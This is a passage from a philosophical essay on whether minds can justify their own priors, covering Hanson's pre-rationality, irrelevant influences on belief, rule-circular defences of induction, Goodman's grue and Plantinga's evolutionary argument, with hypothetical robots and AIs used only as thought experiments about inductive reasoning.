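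Wei Dai took the condition to imply that a rational process must have created the mind, which is often implausible. Hanson replied that he didn't see much connection between the condition and having a rational creator, and that the point was to consider "the info in the way you were created". Demski's reading makes sense of this reply. On that reading, a person doesn't start out pre-rational, and she doesn't have to assume that heredity is a rational process. She learns B, the facts about her origins, and corrects for whatever was arbitrary in them, which leaves a prior whose influences she can regard as sound.

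Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, even though the robot may be unable to correct it. But he thinks Wei Dai found a real gap in Hanson's paper, which doesn't explain how learning B leads from the flawed prior to a better one. Conditioning alone needn't produce a better prior. The robot can condition on the whole history of its creation and still give heads a probability of 2/3, because it considers that history irrelevant to other coins.

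A different robot shows what a solution might look like. Suppose cosmic rays occasionally strike a robot's memory and alter its beliefs. Its engineers can't prevent every strike, but they can design its probabilities so that evidence of a strike on a particular memory cell leads it to distrust and repair the belief stored there. If the damage isn't too great, this robot can improve its beliefs by ordinary conditioning because its prior allows for errors in its own contents. Wei Dai's robot, by contrast, treats its 2/3 as simply the chance of heads.

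Hanson answered the complaint in the discussion under Demski's post. He wrote that nobody should expect a complete procedure for becoming rational from any starting point, so theorists have to collect constraints one at a time, and he had offered one. Demski replied that the question was narrower, since Wei Dai's robot is fully rational by the usual Bayesian standards. He compared Hanson's paper to John Nash's first definition of equilibrium in games. Nash could define an equilibrium without explaining how players would reach it, and game theorists later found that players often can't easily do so, which suggested that the definition demanded too much. Likewise, if nobody can find a route to pre-rationality, that would eventually count against it, but it is too early to hold the lack of one against Hanson.

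Demski also worries that no real agent has a pre-prior. It isn't clear why a mind should care about a constraint on beliefs that it doesn't hold and never uses to make decisions. He suggests looking for conditions within an ordinary prior that would make an agent correct itself once it learned the right B, as the robot with the damaged memory does. Alternatively, theorists could study how irrational agents become rational. He finds logical induction somewhat helpful there, since it describes a reasoner that gradually removes contradictions from its beliefs.

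### Averaging over the people one might have been

An obvious repair is to average the differing beliefs. Demski finds it reasonable for two people to do something like this if they discover that their beliefs differ only because of genetic chance. But a commenter under his post doubted that an average of worthless opinions is worth more than the opinions themselves. In the commenter's example, everybody rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and starts with a credence of a tenth of the number rolled. The average credence is 35%, but it is unclear why switching to it would help.

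Demski answered that averaging removes random scatter but leaves any shared bias unchanged. Switching to the average reduces people's average squared error from 0.452 to 0.423 for a true proposition, and from 0.152 to 0.123 for a false one. Both gains are 0.029, the variance of the credences. The argument extends to any scoring rule on which an average forecast never does worse than the forecasts do on average. Demski thinks that most reasonable rules have this property in practice, though Yudkowsky had argued against averaging by giving one that lacks it.

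The commenter was still partly right, since 35% is no more connected to the facts than the die was. If half the propositions are true, saying 50% every time scores better. Demski himself ranks averaging above doing nothing but below a proper Bayesian update. A Bayesian who learns the average opinion of the species might move towards it, away from it or not at all, depending on what she thinks produced it.

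Genetic chance may have influenced people's preferences as well as their beliefs, and Wei Dai thinks an argument for common priors would apply equally to preferences. That conclusion would be hard to accept. Hanson rejects the parallel, and Demski agrees that averaging values seems less reasonable, although he considers the line between beliefs and preferences somewhat fuzzy. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so both can change without changing any decision. Hanson answers that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant. If he is right, people can have a reason to remove the effects of genetic chance from their beliefs that doesn't apply to their preferences.

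### Oxford, Harvard and irrelevant influences

Philosophers discuss a similar problem about single beliefs. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

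*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as something that affected the belief but doesn't bear on its truth. Such influences are so common that if they always made a belief irrational, hardly any belief would be rational. But someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine clearly ought to reconsider that belief.

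*You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with a harmless case in which White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies his belief, so identifying a belief's cause does not in itself discredit the belief. According to Vavova, White concludes that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they point to something else, such as disagreement with other intelligent people. On this view, if Harvard trains clever students who reject the distinction, Cohen should worry about their disagreement with him.

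Vavova replies that the worry can remain when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, the lack of dissent would be no comfort. This seems right, and it matters for whole priors, because a tendency that every human inherited would produce no disagreement either.

Two other responses would let Cohen keep his belief. The first, from Ronald Dworkin, is that if Cohen has good arguments, he can consider himself lucky that his education led him to them. Vavova objects that this would allow anyone to dismiss evidence of their own errors. Suppose you read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients as part of an experiment and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to push half the participants towards a particular reading of the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by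 recalling how convincing the data looked, since they would also have looked convincing if you had been in the affected half.

Miriam Schoenfield's response relies on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes rationally support more than one opinion. If several sets of standards for weighing evidence are rational, a person who learns that her upbringing gave her one of them needn't have a reason to give it up. She does have a reason if the discovery suggests that she has violated her own standards, and Schoenfield thinks Cohen may be in that position. Wei Dai's robot isn't, because it applies its prior perfectly. On this view, the robot can keep its prior if that prior is one of the rational ones. Hanson would have the robot correct for the toss. He and Schoenfield disagree about whether a prior can be rational when its owner regards it as an accident.

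Vavova's own principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken about it, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Adam Elga and David Christensen had proposed similar principles for disagreement. The bare possibility of error isn't enough. If a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, you have learned nothing new, but if she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put you in one, you have to account for a 50% chance of error.

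The principle is clearer than Hanson's equation about when an origin matters, though Vavova says that how far to revise, and in which direction, depends on the case. It also works best when a mind applies it to only part of its prior. The siblings can set aside their opinions about the shop and use what they know about heredity to assess the gene, but a mind that set aside its whole prior would have nothing left to assess it with.

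### A random draw, a lineage and a designer

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a prior might survive different origins. A mind starts out giving a 70% chance to a wet year. It learns that there are two possible climates, equally likely beforehand, in which 70% or 30% of years are wet, and that it would have received a prior of either 70% or 30%. If r is the chance that its prior matches the climate, the probability it should give to a wet year is

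r × 70% + (1 − r) × 30%.

| Where the prior came from | Chance that it matches the climate | Probability of a wet year, given that origin |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Selection in the present climate | 90% | 66% |
| Selection in an earlier, unrelated climate | 50% | 50% |
| A designer with good weather records | 99% | 69.6% |
| A designer who wanted the mind to be wrong | 10% | 34% |

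A mind can't keep a prior that came from a random draw unless it has some reason to think the draw was connected with the facts. The right replacement depends on which minds the draw could have produced. Correcting for the random origin removes noise, but it produces a learner only if some of those possible minds were learners. Suppose a coin toss gave a mind the backward rule when it could have given it Laplace's. If the mind now divides its credence equally between the two rules, a short run of red balls will put Laplace's rule far ahead, and from then on the mind will learn normally. A mind whose forecasts are all independent random numbers gains much less. Averaging over everything it could have been gives the maximum-entropy prior, which is more accurate than its original forecasts but never learns.

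A mind from a selected lineage can keep much of its prior on questions that affected its ancestors' reproduction, because selection would have favoured a different prior if the facts had been different. It can't keep the quirks that distinguish it from its siblings. Its ancestry also doesn't support its opinions about atoms, because selection wouldn't have changed those opinions whatever atoms were like. A commenter on Demski's post similarly said that the average opinion of the species is a good guide only where there was pressure to be right. The mind also has to estimate r from evidence about its past, and it interprets that evidence with the prior it is checking.

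If a mind was designed, how far it should trust its prior depends on what the designer knew and wanted. LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its optimism, on a scale from −100 to +100, by mashing the number pad. The AI learns well enough to predict the world accurately, but the setting still skews its views about anything it doesn't yet know. Because the programmer was skilled but chose the setting carelessly, the AI can keep the learning algorithm and correct the optimism, though both are part of its prior. If he had chosen the number by studying how things usually turn out, the AI could have kept the setting too.

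## Whether an evolved mind can vouch for itself

An evolved mind that investigates its own ancestry has to interpret the bones, genes and experiments using the same prior it hopes to check. So when Yudkowsky answers the worry about randomly generated minds by pointing to natural selection, he relies on the kind of reasoning he is defending. But a mind with a terrible prior might be able to defend itself in the same way.

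### The reply, premise by premise

Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, describes inductive inferences as those that go from what people have observed to what they haven't, or to general laws. An example is expecting the next piece of bread to be nourishing because earlier bread was. A claim about the distant past can rest on induction too, since nobody alive observed it. Yudkowsky doesn't set out his reply formally, but it seems to need four premises:

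1. Human brains come from a long line of ancestors on which natural selection acted. (Inductive: biologists infer this from fossils, genes and the selection they can observe today.)
2. Among those ancestors, brains that expected regularities to continue left more descendants than brains that expected them to stop. (Inductive: it extends models and recent observations to creatures that nobody watched.)
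3. Offspring inherit their parents' ways of learning. (Inductive: it generalises from the cases of heredity that people have studied.)
4. The regularities that rewarded those brains will continue. (Inductive, and the very point in dispute.)

If all four premises are true, human inductive reasoning should be roughly reliable, at least about the kinds of things that mattered to our ancestors. Someone who distrusts all induction will reject every premise, but someone who doubts only that the future will resemble the past can accept the history without accepting the fourth premise.

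In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no further premise could close this gap. In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon presents the argument as a choice between two kinds of justification. A deductive justification can't work, because any regularity could logically stop tomorrow. An inductive one assumes the kind of inference that needs justifying. The evolutionary reply is an elaborate inductive justification, so Hume's objection applies to it too.

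### Rules that speak for themselves

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of circular argument. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The philosopher Max Black argued in 1954 that rule-circular arguments can be respectable. One of his examples uses the rule that if most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B, the next A will probably be B. Roughly, the argument is that this rule has led from true premises to true conclusions in most past cases, so it will probably do so next time. The premise is only about past cases, so the argument doesn't assume its conclusion.

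Salmon answers by reversing the rule. Under his counter-inductive rule, if most As have *not* been B, the next A will probably be B. This rule has usually failed, so by the rule itself it will probably succeed next time. As in Black's version, the premise is true, the argument follows its rule, and the conclusion isn't among the premises. Salmon also imagines a crystal gazer who checks his method by looking into his ball, where he also sees that science is about to have a run of bad luck.

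Yudkowsky's anti-inductive beings keep their priors because those priors have never worked before, which is Salmon's mirror-image argument. A mind that applies Laplace's rule to a record of 98 successful forecasts gives the next one a 99% chance of success, and a mind that applies the backward rule to a record of 98 failures is just as confident in its next forecast.

Black would exclude the counter-inductive argument, because he allowed an argument of this kind to support only rules that we have no independent reason to reject. Salmon asks what we should say if nobody had yet noticed anything wrong with counter-induction, and whether our own rule might be faulty for reasons we haven't noticed. Black's aim was more modest than answering Hume. He thought someone who already trusts a rule to some degree can learn from its record that it deserves more trust. An inductive mind can use the history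 of its species in this way, but an anti-inductive mind can get just as much encouragement from its own history.

### What might separate the two loops

Yudkowsky's main test is whether a mind can plausibly explain what caused its beliefs to match the world. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a sheet of paper with a claim about helium and an assurance that the claim is true written on it fails this test. If such assurances were evidence, people could learn the structure of the universe in a room with the blinds drawn, which would create information from nothing and violate the second law of thermodynamics. Natural selection provides a way for information about the environment to enter organisms. Dry years kill seeds suited to wet years, so the traits of the surviving lineages reflect the weather.

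A mind that was anti-inductive about everything would have trouble telling such a story, because causal stories depend on laws, and it would treat each observed instance of a law as a reason to expect the law to fail. But by its own standards this would matter little, since it has no reason to prefer explanations that have worked. A mind that is anti-inductive only about the future can tell the same story we do, because it agrees with us about everything that has already happened.

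The two minds might differ in how they use their records. Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, distinguishes the ordinary testing of a method from what he calls self-certification, where the only reason to think an instrument has been accurate is that one trusts it. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, discusses the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. Each day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and therefore that the gauge was right, and by the end of the week she decides that the gauge is reliable. A gauge stuck on "full" would have given the same readings. Yudkowsky objects on similar grounds to the argument that the Bible is the word of God because it says so, since anything that casts doubt on the book also casts doubt on that claim. He would take the claim more seriously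 if the book had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry.

The anti-inductive mind saw the colour of every ball and recorded its failures honestly, so its fault isn't self-certification. Its mistake is in what it infers from the record, though we may not be able to call that a mistake without using our own rule of inference.

Another suggestion is that an inductive mind risks being refuted by its own standards. Yudkowsky notes that religious people often lose their faith from within, for example by noticing that nobody answers their prayers, and says he would have to question induction if the future stopped resembling the past. A mind that treats failure as encouragement also runs this risk, because it would have to count success as evidence against its method.

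Suppose a mind applies the backward rule both to balls and to its own forecasts, and counts a forecast as successful when the colour it favoured comes up. After 100 red balls, it gives white a probability of 101/102. It has favoured white from the second ball on and been wrong all 99 times, so the rule gives its next forecast a 100/101 chance of success. Both numbers are about 99%, so the mind's confidence in white roughly matches its estimate of its own reliability.

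If the colours alternate, starting with red, then after 101 balls the mind has favoured white 50 times and been right every time. Its rule gives white a probability of 52/103, just over a half, when applied to the balls, but only 1/52 when applied to its own perfect record. The mind can't hold both credences, and the contradiction arises because its rule has been working. A mind that used Laplace's rule for both purposes would reach the same two numbers for red, but its low number would come from 50 failures, so the clash would be a good reason to look for a better pattern.

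Each rule could be refuted by its own standard, induction by failing and counter-induction by succeeding. In a world of steady regularities, induction keeps succeeding and counter-induction keeps failing, so neither is refuted. The counter-inductive mind can truthfully say that every draw has tested its rule and none has refuted it.

Yudkowsky suggests, though he hasn't formalised the idea, that circular logic is a fault only within the object level (beliefs about balls or helium), and that a loop of justification through the meta-level (beliefs about how one reasons) is different. *My Kind of Reflection* illustrates this with two questions. An inductive AI can use induction to answer "Does induction work?", because the question is just what probability to give the next observation. But if someone asks *why* induction works, replying that it works is circular logic. He also thinks of the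 AI as inspecting its own transistors the way it would inspect any others.

The nearest thing to a formal version is probably the distinction between rule-circular arguments, which use the rule they defend, and premise-circular arguments, which assume it as a premise. Salmon's mirror image is rule-circular, which is the permitted kind. An anti-inductive AI could ask whether its rule will work next time, inspect its transistors impartially, and decide to leave its code alone.

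### Reliable whether or not anyone can prove it

Externalists in epistemology look for the difference outside the mind. They hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer can't establish by reflection, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. James Van Cleve applied this view to induction in 1984. He argued that if induction is reliable, people can gain justified beliefs by using it before they have any argument that it is reliable. They can then apply induction to its own record and become justified in believing that it is reliable.

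David Papineau defends a similar position in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*. He argues that induction can be logically invalid and still reliable, since a method can work in this world without being guaranteed to work in every possible one. To sceptics who ask for evidence that induction is reliable, he offers its record. This is rule-circular, but he points out that any proof that deduction is reliable also uses deduction. He grants that counter-inductivists can reassure themselves with a mirror image of his argument. He thinks this doesn't weaken his own argument, which he addresses to people who already use induction and have met no good reason to stop.

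Papineau also considers an argument much like Yudkowsky's worry about random minds. On this argument, people in different times and places have explained what they observed using procedures that contradict one another, so most of the procedures must be unreliable, and ours probably is too. He answers that this groups together procedures that may differ in relevant ways. Ours may involve controlled experiments or mathematical precision, while others relied on hearsay or guesswork. Answering Yudkowsky's worry with "But we evolved" is a similar reply, because it takes human minds out of the group of random draws. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on judging which differences are relevant, and a mind makes that judgement with the prior it already has.

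On the externalist view, the anti-inductive mind can say everything that Papineau says, but one of those claims is false, because its rule isn't reliable. This difference between the two loops is real, but neither mind can detect it except by using its own rule. Cíntora Gómez, in *¿Es legítima la justificación*, denies that Papineau's rule-circular argument is a justification at all. Whether it is one depends partly on what we want from a justification. The argument doesn't give a doubter a reason to change their mind, and Papineau never meant it to.

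Most externalists have written about beliefs that a person simply holds or doesn't. Beddor extends the approach to degrees of belief, including priors. He scores accuracy as 1 minus the squared error, so 1 is the best score and 0 the worst. A prior's reliability is its average accuracy across the possible worlds that are relevantly similar to the actual one, and the prior is justified only if this average is high enough. Updating rules get the same kind of score. Suppose that in 99 out of 100 similar worlds, the emerald that follows 98 green ones is also green. Then Laplace's rule scores 0.99 on that emerald, compared with 0.03 for the backward rule.

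Beddor also proves that conditioning is the most reliable way to respond to evidence if the prior is as reliable as possible and the learner always knows exactly what it has learned. A mind with a counter-inductive prior would do better to replace that prior with an inductive one and condition the new prior on its evidence. It won't recognize this, because it expects its own way of updating to be the most reliable.

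The proposal gives a clear sense in which one coherent prior can be better than another, but it depends heavily on which worlds count as similar. If a friendly demon made emeralds behave as the counter-inductive mind expects, in its own world and every nearby one, the two scores would swap. Beddor leaves open whether that mind would then be justified or whether only worlds with normal conditions should count. When Schwarz looked for truth-conducive priors, he found that he could judge which worlds were close only by using his own prior. In Beddor's proposal, the facts determine which worlds are close. This avoids the circularity, but a mind cannot directly determine its own score.

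The threshold has a more awkward problem. Beddor suggests setting it at the highest reliability the agent can achieve, with a lower bar for agents whose cognitive makeup limits them. A mind that could only follow the backward rule would then seem to reach its own maximum, and so to pass.

### Two lineages that have never disagreed

An outsider can point to the anti-inductive mind's record of failure. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman described a rival to ordinary induction that has no such record. He called something "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. Someone who projects "green" expects emeralds first examined afterwards to be green, and someone who projects "grue" expects them to be blue.

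Two hypothetical lineages of the annual plants whose seeds come in wet-year and dry-year forms have both made 70% of their seeds for wet years every year so far. The steady lineage always will, but the bent lineage will switch to 30% next year. In the replicator equation, the ratio between the numbers of two types is multiplied each generation by the ratio of their fitnesses. For these lineages the fitness ratio has been 1 every year, so if they began in equal numbers, selection has left them in equal numbers, however many millions of years have passed.

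Selection will start to separate them next year. If seven of the following ten years are wet, the ratio of the steady lineage to the bent one will rise by a factor of about 30. If only three are wet, it will fall by the same factor. But past selection could not have favored the lineage that will turn out to be right. It has eliminated lineages whose bends came too early, but concluding from this that the next bend will also fail relies on induction again.

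If organisms like the bent lineage are rare, it must be mainly because such variants seldom arise, as with minds that are anti-inductive only about things their ancestors never met. Mutation may almost never produce a way of keeping track of the date. If doing so also reduced the number of descendants by one in a thousand each generation, the steady lineage would be about 22,000 times as large as the bent one after 10,000 generations. Selection would then favor the steady lineage because it lacks the date-tracking mechanism, not because it predicts next year more accurately.

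There may still be a connection between what is easy to build and what will happen. If the laws of chemistry don't change on particular dates, an organism made by chemistry needs extra parts to change its expectations on a particular date, and forecasts that don't depend on the date will keep working. This seems the most promising way to explain why evolved minds aren't bent. But all our evidence that chemical laws don't depend on the date comes from before tomorrow, so a bent mind could accept that evidence and still disagree with us about what follows.

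Bent minds are also a problem for the argument from a rule's record. Every past success of the steady rule was also a success of the bent one, so a bent mind can repeat Black's argument with the same true premise and expect the opposite tomorrow. Colin Howson used a version of Goodman's riddle against Van Cleve in 2000. Marques Segundo replies in *Indução, Confiabilidade e Predicados de Tipo Verdul* (2015) that Howson's argument is self-defeating, but thinks Howson could have undermined the externalist defence by using the riddle differently.

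Lipton proposes that in a good inductive inference, the evidence would have been different if the conclusion had been false. The inference to "all emeralds are grue" fails this requirement, because the emeralds we have seen would still be green if later ones weren't blue. He thinks that whether the evidence would have been different depends on physics, not logic. That seems right, but a bent mind would also have bent beliefs about physics, so it would reach different conclusions about what would have happened.

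Papineau concludes from Goodman's riddle that simple generalisation from instances can't be reliable, and that scientists must do something more selective. Medical researchers who want the cause of chickenpox start from a limited list of candidates, such as viruses, and eliminate all but one. The list comes from more general science, which rests on still more general science, and so on down to basic physics. He tentatively suggests that physicists consider only theories with a certain kind of simplicity, so they conclude that the world is simple in that way, and this conclusion explains why their method works. He says that people can't know this kind of simplicity without investigation, and that the preference for it isn't innate. If so, the method that does most to keep us from projecting "grue" in physics came from a few centuries of science rather than from natural selection, and its defence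 is again rule-circular.

### Plantinga's argument

Since the early 1990s the philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued that the evolutionary story does more than fail to support our trust in our own minds. He thinks that it destroys that trust for anyone who believes evolution was unguided. Let R be the claim that our cognitive faculties are reliable, N the claim that there is no God or anything like one, and E the claim that our faculties arose by evolution. Plantinga's argument concerns the conditional probability

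P(R | N and E).

Alvin Plantinga argues that if naturalism is true and our cognitive faculties evolved, the probability that those faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Someone who believes in both naturalism and evolution and sees this has a reason to doubt that their faculties are reliable. They then have a reason to doubt every belief those faculties produce, including their belief in naturalism and evolution. He therefore concludes that nobody can rationally believe in both.

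Plantinga gives a low probability because selection acts on behaviour, and many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same behaviour. His example is a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever Paul sees one, he runs away to look for a better prospect, because he thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him. Plantinga also considers the possibility that a belief's content doesn't affect behaviour, in which case a belief is as likely to be false as true. With 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters are true would then be less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

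That figure describes a mind whose beliefs are as random as coin tosses. Evidence that selection can favour accuracy counts against using it for beliefs about food and predators. Paul would also need a separate convenient mistake for every other danger, much as the animal that took every rustle for a snake needed a separate adjustment for every decision. Some philosophers think a belief gets its content partly from its causes and effects. They can object, as Davidson might, that an interpreter would have little reason to attribute such strange attitudes to Paul.

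In 1998, Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober objected more generally that even if R is improbable given N and E alone, people have much more evidence than that. Someone who knows only that a lottery was fair should think it very unlikely that ticket 48,213 won, but can reasonably believe it after watching the draw. Likewise, we have found that our eyes, memories and forecasts agree with one another and succeed. Plantinga replies that all this evidence reaches us through the faculties in doubt. He compares us to someone who learns he has taken a drug that makes most people unreliable, and who can't reassure himself by thinking it over.

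The comparison works only if the person has good reason to believe in the drug, and our reasons for believing in evolution come from faculties that we already trust to some degree. It also treats reliability as all or nothing. Selection makes some abilities more reliable than others, and the threat is greatest for beliefs that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. The theory of evolution is one of these, which may be the strongest point in Plantinga's favour. Scientists can answer that they built the theory from observations that ordinary perception can check, but they relied on induction to do so.

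Someone who believed in a God who wanted people to have reliable minds would assign a high value to P(R). But they would still depend on the faculties that led them to that belief, and a mind that was wrong about nearly everything could get the same reassurance from believing in a creator of its own.

### With nothing independent left

In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), Sharon Street uses an evolutionary argument against the view that facts about what counts as a reason to believe something are independent of anyone's attitudes. Creatures that treated past regularities as a reason to expect more of them would have found food and escaped predators whether or not such independent facts existed. If selection shaped our judgements about reasons without regard to these facts, a match between the two would be a remarkable coincidence. We can't check whether they match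 either, because checking would use further judgements about reasons, which selection also shaped. Street avoids this problem by holding that reasons depend on the attitudes of the creatures who have them.

The drawback of that solution is that a fully coherent anti-inductive mind would seem to have the reasons it thinks it has. We could still say that its forecasts will fail and that it will probably starve, but not that it is ignoring a reason that applies to it regardless of its attitudes.

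Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) examines arguments like Street's, mainly as they apply to morality. A person who sets aside all her moral beliefs to ask whether evolution led them astray can assume nothing about what is right or wrong, so she can't tell whether the attitudes that helped her ancestors survive are mistaken. If she also sets aside all her beliefs about reasons, she has no reason left to believe anything, including that she is mistaken. Vavova's principle tells people to revise a belief when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, and she says that merely lacking an independent reason to think oneself right doesn't call for revision.

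Her point carries over to induction. If someone sets aside induction as a whole, they also lose their beliefs about fossils, heredity and ancestral savannas, so the story of evolution can't give them a reason to distrust induction or an independent reason to trust it. Likewise, once the anti-inductive mind sets aside everything it believes because of its rule, it has no evidence left that the rule is bad, and Vavova's principle doesn't require it to change.

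### Three senses of "non-arbitrary"

Yudkowsky's reply suggests that natural selection gives human minds a starting point that isn't arbitrary. "Not arbitrary" could mean that the facts caused the starting point, that a neutral judge would approve of it, or that the mind itself endorses it on reflection.

| Mind | The facts shaped its prior | It endorses its prior on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and inductive | Yes, on matters that affected its ancestors | It can |
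| Evolved and bent from tomorrow | Yes, on the same matters | It can |
| Anti-inductive, drawn at random | No | It can |

All three minds can endorse themselves, so endorsement can't be what makes the human case special. Evolved minds do differ from random ones in that the facts caused their priors. If ancestral conditions had been different, the priors would have been too, and Hanson's pre-rationality requires this kind of connection. The difference holds whether or not the mind can prove anything. But those facts are all in the past, so they don't distinguish a steady mind from a bent one.

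A neutral judge is harder to find. A judge with no prior couldn't follow the argument, and Yudkowsky remarks that there is no argument one can explain to a rock. A maximum-entropy prior would let her follow it, but she would never learn from the evidence. A better candidate is a judge who starts with equal credence in Laplace's rule and the backward rule. After seeing ten red balls drawn in a row, she will favour Laplace's rule by 3,628,800 to 1. An inductive mind can therefore win against an anti-inductive one before a judge who initially favoured neither.

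The judge's verdict changes if she also considers a bent rule, which matches Laplace's rule for the first ten balls and the backward rule from the eleventh. If she starts by giving all three rules equal probability, the ten balls practically eliminate the backward rule but leave the other two equally probable. Laplace's rule gives the next ball an 11/12 chance of being red and the bent rule gives it 1/12, so her probability of red is one half. To expect red, she would have had to favour Laplace's rule over the bent rule before she saw any balls.
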